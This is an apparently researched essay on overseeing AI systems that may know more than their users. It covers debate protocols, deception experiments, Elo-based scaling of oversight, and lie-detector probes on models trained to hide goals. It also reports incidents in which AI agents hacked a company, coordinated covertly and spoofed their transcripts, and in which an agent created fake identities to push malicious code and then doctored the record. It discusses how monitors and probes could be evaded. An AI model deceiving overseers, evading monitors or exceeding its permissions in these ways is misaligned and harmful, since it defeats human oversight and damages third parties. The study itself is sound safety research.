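AI researchers would like to use such methods to check systems that know more than their users. One obstacle is that many of the claims they care about depend on human judgement. Nobody can turn the question of whether a contract is fair into polynomials, for example. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats human judgement as a "black box", a source of answers whose workings nobody can inspect, and points out that IP = PSPACE is false once a calculation may consult one.

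In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers while a person judges which one told her the most useful truth. In their example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to know about passports beforehand, because each side has a reason to mention whatever hurts the other's case.

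Counting prime numbers shows how the method could work on a problem far too hard for the judge to solve alone. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below a trillion and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about forty rounds they are arguing over a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that one number is prime.

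If both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a judge with modest power can settle any PSPACE question, even one that depends on a black box. The judge also needs to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one debater, Alice, writes out every step of a calculation, and the other, Bob, points to one mistake. For a calculation with about a million steps, the judge needs to read only 23 binary digits, most of which specify where to look.

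Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they say that only experiments can show where this holds. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives some evidence for the claim, reporting that judges in several experiments were more accurate when they heard a debate than when they questioned a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests in which oversight succeeded less often as the system being overseen grew stronger.

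### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a way to lie that an equally capable opponent may be unable to refute. They had people debate physics questions in front of human judges and found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

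Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to anyone who could factor it. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater can still claim that it is prime and support the claim with two statements, that it has no prime factor smaller than some number X and that it has none larger. The honest debater knows that at least one statement is false. To say which, he would have to learn something about the factors, and to show exactly where the false statement fails, he would have to find one.

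A dishonest debater can also claim that an honest argument must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge then sees a long argument from one side and a vague doubt from the other, whichever side is lying. If she picks a step of the dishonest argument at random, it is almost always correct. If one step in 10,000 is bad, she would have to check about 6,900 of them for a 69 per cent chance of finding it.

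Barnes and Christiano don't expect the RSA-2048 example to fool anyone, because the two arguments look so different. The physics debates worried them more. In their recipe, the dishonest debater chooses a statement that sounds relevant and would be true about half the time if his answer were wrong, argues that it supports his answer, and repeats. If he does this often enough, he ends up with plenty of false statements to build on, without knowing which ones are false.

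This removes much of the protection that debate seemed to offer. An earlier analysis had suggested that a judge could settle even NEXP questions if the debaters had unlimited computing power and the debate included a form of cross-examination. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when the debaters' power is limited, the judge can trust only what the debaters could have verified with their own computing resources. They also note that experts are often rightly confident of things they can't support with an argument that a layperson could check step by step. An honest expert may therefore lose such a debate.

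### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper avoids the problem by having Alice write out her whole argument in steps a person could check. Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In the basic version, the number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. An honest debater also needs only a reasonable amount of computing time to win, even against a liar with no such limit.

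Bob and the judge can stop Alice from changing her story by questioning separate copies of her that can't communicate. This is easy with an AI system, because they can run it again without the earlier messages. MIP = NEXP requires the same separation, and the method fails if the copies find a way to pass messages.

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so another theorem allows for random variation. Suppose Alice leaves a study out of a review of research on caffeine and learning, and predicts that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge puts the question to a sample of people and compares the result with Alice's figure. The theorem requires that small changes in people's answers have only a limited effect on the conclusion. If the probability of each answer shifts by at most δ, the conclusion's probability must shift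 by less than *K*δ, where *K* measures how sensitive the argument is to such changes.

The number of human judgements grows with *K*² and not with the length of the argument, but it can still be huge. With *K* = 1, the published procedure requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question. That figure is a poor guide to what a practical system would need, because researchers rarely try to keep the constants small in proofs like this, and the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked by computer uses different constants.

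The bigger limitation is that the theorems assume an honest debater can write out the argument at all. They therefore don't cover an expert who is right for reasons she can't spell out, or any AI system whose knowledge has the same form. The theorems also assume that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately and that those judgements, taken together, are right.

### Estimating where the error might be

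*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) lets Bob admit that he doesn't know where the flaw is. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into a few smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, assigns each a probability of being true. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. At the end, a person judges what is left. Alice gains if she was right about the direction of Bob's error, and she gains more if the error was larger.

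Suppose Alice offers ten claims, one of them false, and neither she nor Bob knows which one. Bob gives each claim a 10 per cent chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true claim, where Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does the same with that claim, his error falls to 0.01. Because she can't tell where Bob is badly wrong, she gains very little from obfuscation.

The proof uses the same idea as pseudorandom numbers, but this time it helps the honest side. Bob needs only probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he can have them with a limited amount of extra computing. That amount rises steeply with the number of claims in each round, *q*, because it contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), which is about a billion when *q* is ten.

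The theorem makes one demand on Alice's argument, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call *stability*. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρε. Suppose two-thirds of published studies say that a drug works, and the conclusion depends on the majority. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, which makes ρ equal to 4. By contrast, a proof in which each of a thousand steps must be right has a ρ of 1,000. (The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of a fault in the definition of stability. Three of the authors found the error, and a revision of July 2026 corrects it.)

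An unstable argument doesn't help a dishonest Alice, because Bob can still beat her, but an honest Alice may lose if her only argument is unstable. She may therefore be unable to defend true claims that depend on many delicate steps.

The theorem has two other limitations. It shows that a suitable Bob exists for each Alice, but the procedure that constructs him needs the right answers, so developers can't simply run it and would have to hope that ordinary training finds him. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so a system could answer nearly all of them honestly and still lie about the few that matter most, much as MI5's double agents sent many true reports before Normandy.

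### Work of 2026

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average with a guarantee for each question. Alice breaks up her claim and says which parts are true. Bob can then pick a part to pursue, or show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that most papers in a field support a method, and lists two-thirds of them as supporting it. At least a quarter of the papers on her list don't support it, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding one by picking at random. If she lists only 50 papers out of 99, a single error would overturn her majority, and Bob wins by pointing this out.

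The judge's chance of catching the lie in one debate falls as the argument gets deeper. With a ρ of 4 and five levels, it is at least 1 in 1,024 (4⁵), so he would need about 4,700 debates for a 99 per cent chance of catching it. That is still far fewer than the 9.5 billion or so claims the full argument would contain with 99 parts at each level. Li and colleagues also prove that no method that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better for a given argument.

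Their Bob follows a fixed procedure, so he doesn't have to outwit Alice or guess her strategy. That makes the result more relevant to a large capability gap than the earlier debate theorems, which rely on two strong opponents. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) remove the second AI system, doubting that developers can count on having two equally able systems, one of them truthful.

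Chen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a single prover can't prove every calculation involving a black box. If the result depends on every answer the black box gives, the verifier has to check them all. But they show that spot checks are enough if the result would stay the same with a small proportion of the answers wrong. If it can tolerate errors in 1 per cent of them, she has to check roughly hundreds of answers, and that number doesn't grow in proportion to the size of the calculation. They also give a method for a black box with a particular algebraic structure, though nobody has shown that human judgement has that structure.

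These theorems don't explain how an AI system would learn to debate honestly. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study this in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, where the debaters have to work out the judge's standards from her verdicts. In some of their examples, debaters learn the right answers after a fixed number of mistakes if they cooperate, but never learn them if they oppose each other. They also prove that a few wrong verdicts can disproportionately increase the number of mistakes the debaters make. For any number *d* above one, there are problems on which the debaters can learn with only *d* mistakes if the judge is always right, but make at least some fixed multiple of *d* × *k* mistakes if she is wrong *k* times.

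Lechner and colleagues also question whether computing power is the right way to describe the gap between people and AI systems. Like people, an AI system probably can't solve the hardest problems in PSPACE. They think its main advantage is more likely that it has learned facts about the world that people haven't.

### Which claims can take an exact form

If the stronger party's advantage is that it knows facts the analyst doesn't, a proof about a calculation helps her only when she can trust the data that went into it. In an interactive proof, both sides can see the two graphs. At the dummy airfield, the deceiver supplies the photographs. He could prove that a file contains pictures of fifty aircraft even though the aircraft are canvas dummies. Irving and colleagues make the same point about debate, which can't settle whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin.

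| Claim | An exact form of it | What the analyst still needs |
|---|---|---|
| This program came from this source code | Rebuilding the program gives an identical file | A compiler that the suspect hasn't tampered with |
| Nobody has altered these records since Monday | Their hashes match the ones deposited on Monday | Evidence that the records were true on Monday |
| There are fifty fighters in the east | A count at an agreed place and time | A camera or observer that the deceiver doesn't control |
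| This AI system will never reveal a certain password | No input up to a given length makes it print the password | A prover powerful enough to supply the proof |
| The system has no hidden aim | None that investigators agree on | A definition, and a way to test it |

The password claim is an exact statement about a known calculation if the system always gives the same response to the same input. If the system reads up to 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs, and a single bad one would make the claim false. A prover with unlimited computing power could still convince a weak verifier that there are no bad inputs. Developers have no such prover, and they don't generally know how to find a shorter proof for a large AI system.

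"It will never help anyone do serious harm" is harder, because someone has to judge what counts as serious harm. That brings back the black box and the conditions about stability and reliable judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) warns that debate may work less well on such questions. Without an objective answer to check against, the judge may find it much harder to tell a merely persuasive argument from a sound one.

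A claim about motives is even harder to check. An AI system whose only aim is to help its users and one that helps them while waiting for a chance to pursue another aim may have given the same answer to every question so far. Developers could instead list things the system must never do and look for proof that it won't do them. But the list would cover only the harms somebody had thought of, and a more capable system might find others.

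Human investigators have the same difficulty, and sometimes get around it by asking for something they can check, such as the names that the Cuban defector Aspillaga gave the CIA. This depends on the other side being willing to answer. A regulator or an arms inspector can treat a missing proof as a failure if an honest party could have supplied one. An analyst watching an enemy airfield in wartime can't demand proof and has to work with whatever evidence reaches her.

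## How well do AI systems keep a cover consistent?

Meta built an AI system called CICERO to play *Diplomacy*, a board game in which players form alliances by exchanging messages. Park and colleagues report that CICERO's servers once failed for ten minutes during a game. When a human player asked where it had been, CICERO replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. A system that gives an excuse like this has to keep its story consistent only if somebody asks about the girlfriend.

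Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deception by AI systems, tested GPT-4o on 14 tasks for OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). In four of them, the model had to create, sustain or exploit false beliefs while doing something else. It performed weakly on these, although it was good at answering written questions about what other people believe. Apollo made only a modest effort to bring out the model's abilities, so the result may understate them. In December 2024, Apollo published interviews with models that had just misbehaved in a test, and OpenAI's o1 often kept denying what it had done. But a flat denial is easier to keep up than a story, because it adds few claims that could conflict.

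### A questioner who knows part of the answer

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Along*, set a harder task. One AI system, the deceiver, has to protect a secret, such as that Diana works on the Escalation team, which is in the Support department of the Operations division. Another questions it. Both have the company's organisation chart, and the questioner may already know part of the answer, for example that Diana is in Operations. The deceiver isn't told what the questioner knows. It wins only if the questioner ends the conversation confident of a wrong answer and has learned nothing true.

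A questioner who knows about Operations will immediately catch the lie if the deceiver puts Diana in the wrong division, but might miss a lie about her department. The questioner keeps a trust score that starts at five. It lowers the score when it notices a contradiction or an evasion, raises it when the deceiver correctly answers a question whose answer the questioner already knows, and ends the conversation if the score reaches zero.

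Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, fooled the questioner in 58 per cent of all conversations but in only 34 per cent of those where the questioner began with some knowledge. Those conversations were about two-thirds of the total, so the model must have fooled nearly every questioner that began with none. A single fact from outside the deceiver's control accounted for most of the difference, as Jones's advice about independent channels would lead us to expect.

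Xiao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, to do the same job. They then instructed the questioner to act as a "cross-examiner", which asks for the same information from several angles, or a "bluffer", which pretends to know things it doesn't. The table gives the share of conversations in which each deceiver succeeded when the questioner had some real knowledge.

| Deceiver | Ordinary questioner | Cross-examiner | Bluffer |
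|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, told simply to mislead | 4% | 3% | 6% |
| Qwen3-14B, told to work out what the questioner believes | 13% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with the same instructions | 34% | 35% | 21% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained to fool the questioner | 34% | 33% | 46% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained to fool it and to guess what it knows | 42% | 31% | 34% |

Cross-examination made little difference to most of the deceivers. It seems to have hurt the one with the most training, but each test used only about a hundred conversations, so some of that drop may be due to chance. One likely reason for the small effect is that the cover consists of only three facts, and a deceiver that remembers them can repeat them however it is questioned. A cover with hundreds of facts would give a cross-examiner more chances to find a contradiction.

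Bluffing worked better against Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini correctly inferred the ordinary questioner's knowledge about half the time but the bluffer's only a quarter of the time, and it fooled the bluffer less often. An analyst can apparently protect herself by making it hard to tell what she knows. But the tactic isn't reliable, because the model trained only to fool questioners did better against the bluffer than against anyone else.

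In another version of the experiment, Xiao and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-14B only for guessing what the questioner already knew, not for fooling it. The model's success rate at fooling ordinary questioners with some knowledge still rose from 13 to 41 per cent. It learned to ask questions to find out which falsehoods the questioner could check. To improve, it mostly needed that information rather than better falsehoods.

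The researchers had told these models to deceive, and the questioners were AI systems too. The conversations were short, averaging fewer than five questions for the best deceiver. A human investigator who had a week and could check claims by phone would be a much harder test.

### Lies over several rounds

In *Fig*, Gu, Wang and Ouporov (2026) studied longer deceptions in a wider range of games. Fig is a program that invents games, or changes the rules of existing ones, to tempt AI players into a chosen kind of behaviour. Gu and colleagues counted behaviour as deception only when a player kept someone else believing something false over several turns and adapted its later statements to maintain that belief.

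Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, played 31 such games three times each with instructions to win. Gu and colleagues left out Claude because it refused to play. The models attempted a sustained deception in 55 per cent of the games that the judge could score. Not all of these attempts became complete deceptions, and fewer still achieved their purpose. Gu and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to maintain a deception over many turns. By contrast, players that tried to exploit a loophole usually succeeded.

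A small chance of error in each round can produce a drop like this. A deceiver with a 5 per cent chance of slipping in each round will get through one round 95 per cent of the time and ten rounds about 60 per cent of the time. But the drop could also have other causes. A perfectly consistent deception can still fail because the opponent has no use for the false information, and human reviewers noticed that some players had misunderstood the rules. An AI judge classified what counted as deception, and its labels matched those of human reviewers in 86 to 89 per cent of the cases they checked.

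### Contradictions in systems that weren't hiding anything

An analyst may be able to find contradictions in a system's answers even if she can't otherwise judge them. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tried this with Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any person. Leela scores a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Even a grandmaster may be unable to say whether 0.3 is the right score. But if the board has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating it 90 degrees doesn't change the correct score. If Leela scores the rotated board differently, a beginner can tell that at least one score is wrong.

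Fluri and colleagues tried such changes on 200,000 positions. The score moved by more than 0.05 in 20 per cent of them, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent, about 180 positions. A search program that built new positions from those with the worst contradictions found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling.

More searching made Leela stronger and more consistent. Examining eight times as many possible continuations cut its contradictions by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. If that pattern continued, cutting them a thousandfold would take about 2,000 to 500,000 times as much searching.

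They also asked language models for forecasts. GPT-4, released in March 2023, made far fewer simple contradictions than GPT-3.5 but only somewhat fewer complicated ones. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 1. GPT-3.5's totals were off by more than 0.2 for 53 per cent of such pairs, and GPT-4's for 11 per cent. On a more complicated test, which compared four probabilities using Bayes's rule, GPT-3.5 was inconsistent on 69 per cent of the questions and GPT-4 on 59 per cent.

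Fluri and colleagues then told GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before it answered. Its failures on the simple test fell from 11 to 3 per cent, but it did no better on Bayes's rule and slightly worse when they reworded a question. This is encouraging for analysts, because an opponent that has prepared for the checks it expects may still fail others. But this was one experiment with an old model, and training might improve consistency more broadly than an instruction did.

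None of these systems was trying to hide anything. A deceiver in Leela's place would have a reason to make its scores for the two boards agree, and it could do so by calculating one score and giving it for every rotation, even if that score was wrong. The experiments show that superhuman ability doesn't automatically bring consistency, but not how consistent a system could be if it tried. Fluri and colleagues hoped that such tests might also expose lies, on the assumption that consistency is easier for someone telling the truth. That assumption is weak for a deceiver that answers from one detailed false model of the world.

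Later work has used contradictions to look for deception directly. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception as a "strategic inconsistency", in which the model answers one question correctly but gives a wrong answer to a related question where the error serves some aim. A model that is simply mistaken should be wrong both times. This test can catch a deceiver that lies only when it has something to gain from that question. But a deceiver with a fully consistent cover would also be wrong both times, so the test would class it as mistaken.

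### A rating for deceivers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how much a capability gap helps the stronger side. They had language models play each other in four games, with one side trying to deceive or escape and the other trying to stop it. They rated the players on the Elo scale, which chess federations use. The chance that the overseer wins is

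1 / (1 + 10^((deceiver's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

If the overseer and the deceiver have equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. It wins 24 per cent of the time if the deceiver is 200 points ahead, and 9 per cent if the deceiver is 400 points ahead.

Each model has a general rating, as well as separate ratings for deceiving and overseeing in each game. Engels and colleagues took the general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. They fitted lines to show how skill in each game rises with general ability. If skill in a game rises half as fast as general ability, a general lead of 400 points becomes a lead of 200 points in that game.

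The estimates for a general gap of 400 points allow for intermediate steps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one, and oversight fails if any step fails.

| Game | What the deceiver does | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Argues for the wrong answer in front of a judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Hides among five villagers, who vote to remove one player each day | 13.5% |
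| Backdoor Code | Hides a trap in a working program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Tries to escape from an imaginary laboratory | 9.4% |

By this estimate, listening to a debate makes the judge barely more accurate than tossing a coin, which would be right half the time, even though Debate looks much safer than Mafia.

Engels and colleagues say that random players almost never win the other games, but this seems inconsistent with the rules of Mafia. If the villagers ignored the discussion and removed a player at random each day, they would catch the Mafia player 38 or 47 per cent of the time, depending on whether the game starts by day or by night, which is about three times the estimate of 13.5 per cent. Either a much stronger deceiver would steer the vote so well that the villagers would do better to ignore the discussion, or the fitted lines are too pessimistic.

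The games give less support to the idea that deception improves faster than detection. In Mafia, both sides improved with general ability, but the villagers improved faster. In Wargames, stronger models escaped no more often than weaker ones. Stronger models won more often at Backdoor Code, but mainly because more of their programs worked, and among working programs their traps were no harder to spot than those of weaker models.

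Extending these lines to a far larger gap is risky. Engels and colleagues assume that skill keeps rising in a straight line, although their own theory says that it levels off in any game. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, and more intelligence can't help either one. Nobody knows whether deception has a similar ceiling. The scale also can't measure how far ahead a player is if it never loses. If one side wins all fifty games, the gap could be 700 points or 7,000.

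A rating also doesn't show why a deceiver wins. The same system might beat an analyst who can only read its messages but lose to one who can also inspect its internals.

### Reading the model's own calculations

A language model turns a question into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers before it produces each piece of its answer. The people who run the model can record these numbers without asking it anything, which gives them a possible source of evidence that human interrogators have never had.

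In an example from *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), researchers told a Llama model to lie in response to a question whose correct answer was Canberra. They converted the activations at each layer into the word the model would have produced if it had stopped there. A few steps before the reply began, the late layers confidently predicted "Canberra". The model then moved through several possible lies, including Sydney and Perth, before settling on Melbourne.

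A *probe* is a small program that automates this kind of reading by learning from labelled examples which patterns of activations go with a lie. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts in *Telling FIBS*. The labels marked whether a transcript contained a statement that the model had good reason to think false, for instance because it contradicted something earlier in the conversation. Most transcripts ended with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?"

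To test a new conversation, the researchers add a similar question and write the model's reply themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No". They then compare the probe's scores for the two replies.

In one set of tests, AI agents worked on an ordinary task while secretly carrying out another. The probes scored up to 0.987 on the scale Sadasivan and colleagues used for text detectors, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best monitor that read only what the agents did scored 0.977. The difference was larger when detectors were allowed to flag only 1 per cent of innocent steps. At that limit, the best probe on one large model caught at least 25 percentage points more of the guilty steps than an AI monitor reading the transcript.

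Most of the flagged steps could still be innocent, as with any check for something rare. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept that false alarms may be a problem in practice.

A more revealing test used two versions of the same model, each trained to pursue a different hidden goal and to deny it. Both denied having one particular goal, but only one of them was lying, and nobody could tell which from the text. A probe detected 94 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the honest denials. The verbal cover was consistent, but the calculations behind it differed from those behind the truth. Such evidence could separate an honest reporter from a human simulator, which could never be identified from its answers alone.

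The probes test for statements the model "believes" to be false, so they don't detect true statements that mislead. They would miss most of what Garbo told his German controllers to win their trust.

### Whether the deceiver controls this channel too

One of the trained models had a different weakness. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before each conversation, marked the user as either a free or an enterprise customer. The model steered enterprise customers' questions about computer chips towards an imaginary firm called Bird Labs and denied doing so, but it behaved normally with free users. The probe caught 94 per cent of its denials to enterprise customers. It flagged only 2 per cent when the model gave the same denial to free users who asked the same question.

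Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model plays for free users "believes" that it has no hidden goal. The landlord of the village pub could be in a similar position. If the deceiver convinces him that a squadron has arrived, he will pass a lie detector when he repeats the story to the analyst's agent. A deceiver inside an AI system might likewise speak through a part of the system that believes the cover, and the probe would correctly classify the speaker as sincere.

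*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested whether an earlier set of lie detectors could tell factual answers from false ones that models gave while playing 15 characters who reject established facts. Many of the detectors failed to flag the false answers, and often they were tracking something that only tended to accompany truth in their training examples. An analyst could wrongly assume that such a detector shows what the model believes.

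Developers might also train the deceiver to defeat the probe without intending to. If they rewarded a model whenever the probe detected no lie, the model could become honest or could learn to lie in ways the probe misses. Training against consistency checks can have the same two results. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave, two of the researchers behind *Telling FIBS*, had earlier published a paper on both outcomes, *Preference learning with lie detectors can induce honesty or evasion*. In the tests described above, nobody had trained the models to evade the probes. The models also don't seem to have hidden their goals very deeply. On a typical hidden goal, comparing how likely the model itself was to admit or deny the lie worked about as well as the best kind of probe.

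The probes generally worked better on large models than on the smallest ones. This is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that a more capable model doesn't automatically become harder to read. That reassurance wouldn't extend to a model that knew about the probe and could adjust its own calculations, or to one that could change the program that records them.

Developers also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. A model can influence this reasoning more easily than its activations, because it composes the text itself. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor.

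### Two incidents in July 2026

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two members of METR, an American organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what had happened. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a secondhand summary, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

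Cuba needed officers to manage its double agents, and one of those officers eventually defected. The OpenAI agents worked without officers but still had to tell each other what to do, and their messages and reasoning gave investigators a detailed record. A single system doing all the work inside one long calculation would leave no messages.

However, noze also says that 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined were "spoofed". If so, the agents had some influence over the evidence against them, and an investigator would need to compare the transcripts with records the agents couldn't access.

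The other incident involved a real attempt to maintain false identities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether several AI models could solve a cybersecurity challenge. In one run, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Scientific American reports that the agent first researched the project's maintainers, then created fake online identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused.

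The fake people were meant to look like independent support for the change, just as the double agents supported one another's reports about Patton's army. But the maintainer didn't need to find out who they were. Whatever they said about the code, it had to contain the malicious part for the attack to work, and a maintainer can read code. According to DHInsights, another secondhand account, the agent doctored the record after being found out, but by then the maintainer had already seen the code.

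This may not be the best cover that Mythos 5 could produce. AISI's technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. A system that thinks it is in an exercise may take less care over a false identity.

### The covers nobody found

AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. The true rate is at least that, and higher if the investigators missed any cases. If they found only half, it would be about 16 per cent. They can't work out how many they missed from the ten they found, because a missed case looks like an ordinary run.

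An analyst could try to estimate how many deceptive transcripts have been missed the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake, by sampling twice. In an invented example, one team reads a set of transcripts and finds 20 deceptive ones, a second team uses a probe on the same set and finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The readers found two-thirds of the probe's cases. If the two methods are independent, the readers probably found about two-thirds of all the cases, so there should be about 30 in total. The teams found 25 between them, so they probably missed about five.

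Suppose that another hundred transcripts contain covers good enough to fool both teams. The two lists would be the same, and so would the estimate of 30, because the method counts only covers that the teams had some chance of detecting.

Developers can also plant deceptions and see how many their monitors catch, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did with hidden goals. That gives a detection rate, but only for the kinds of deception that developers know how to plant. A probe that catches 94 per cent of planted lies might catch far fewer of the lies told by a system that had designed its own cover.

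Investigations of known incidents also tend to be narrow. Redwood Research says that virtually all the data on the Hugging Face attack came from 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. The investigation did not cover what they wrote in those earlier weeks.

Some of this evidence may become more useful as tests improve. A developer who keeps an old model and its transcripts can run the transcripts through the model again to recalculate the activations, then apply a probe that didn't exist at the time, much as stored urine samples from the London Olympics could be retested with better methods. This depends on the deceiver never having had access to the stored model or transcripts.
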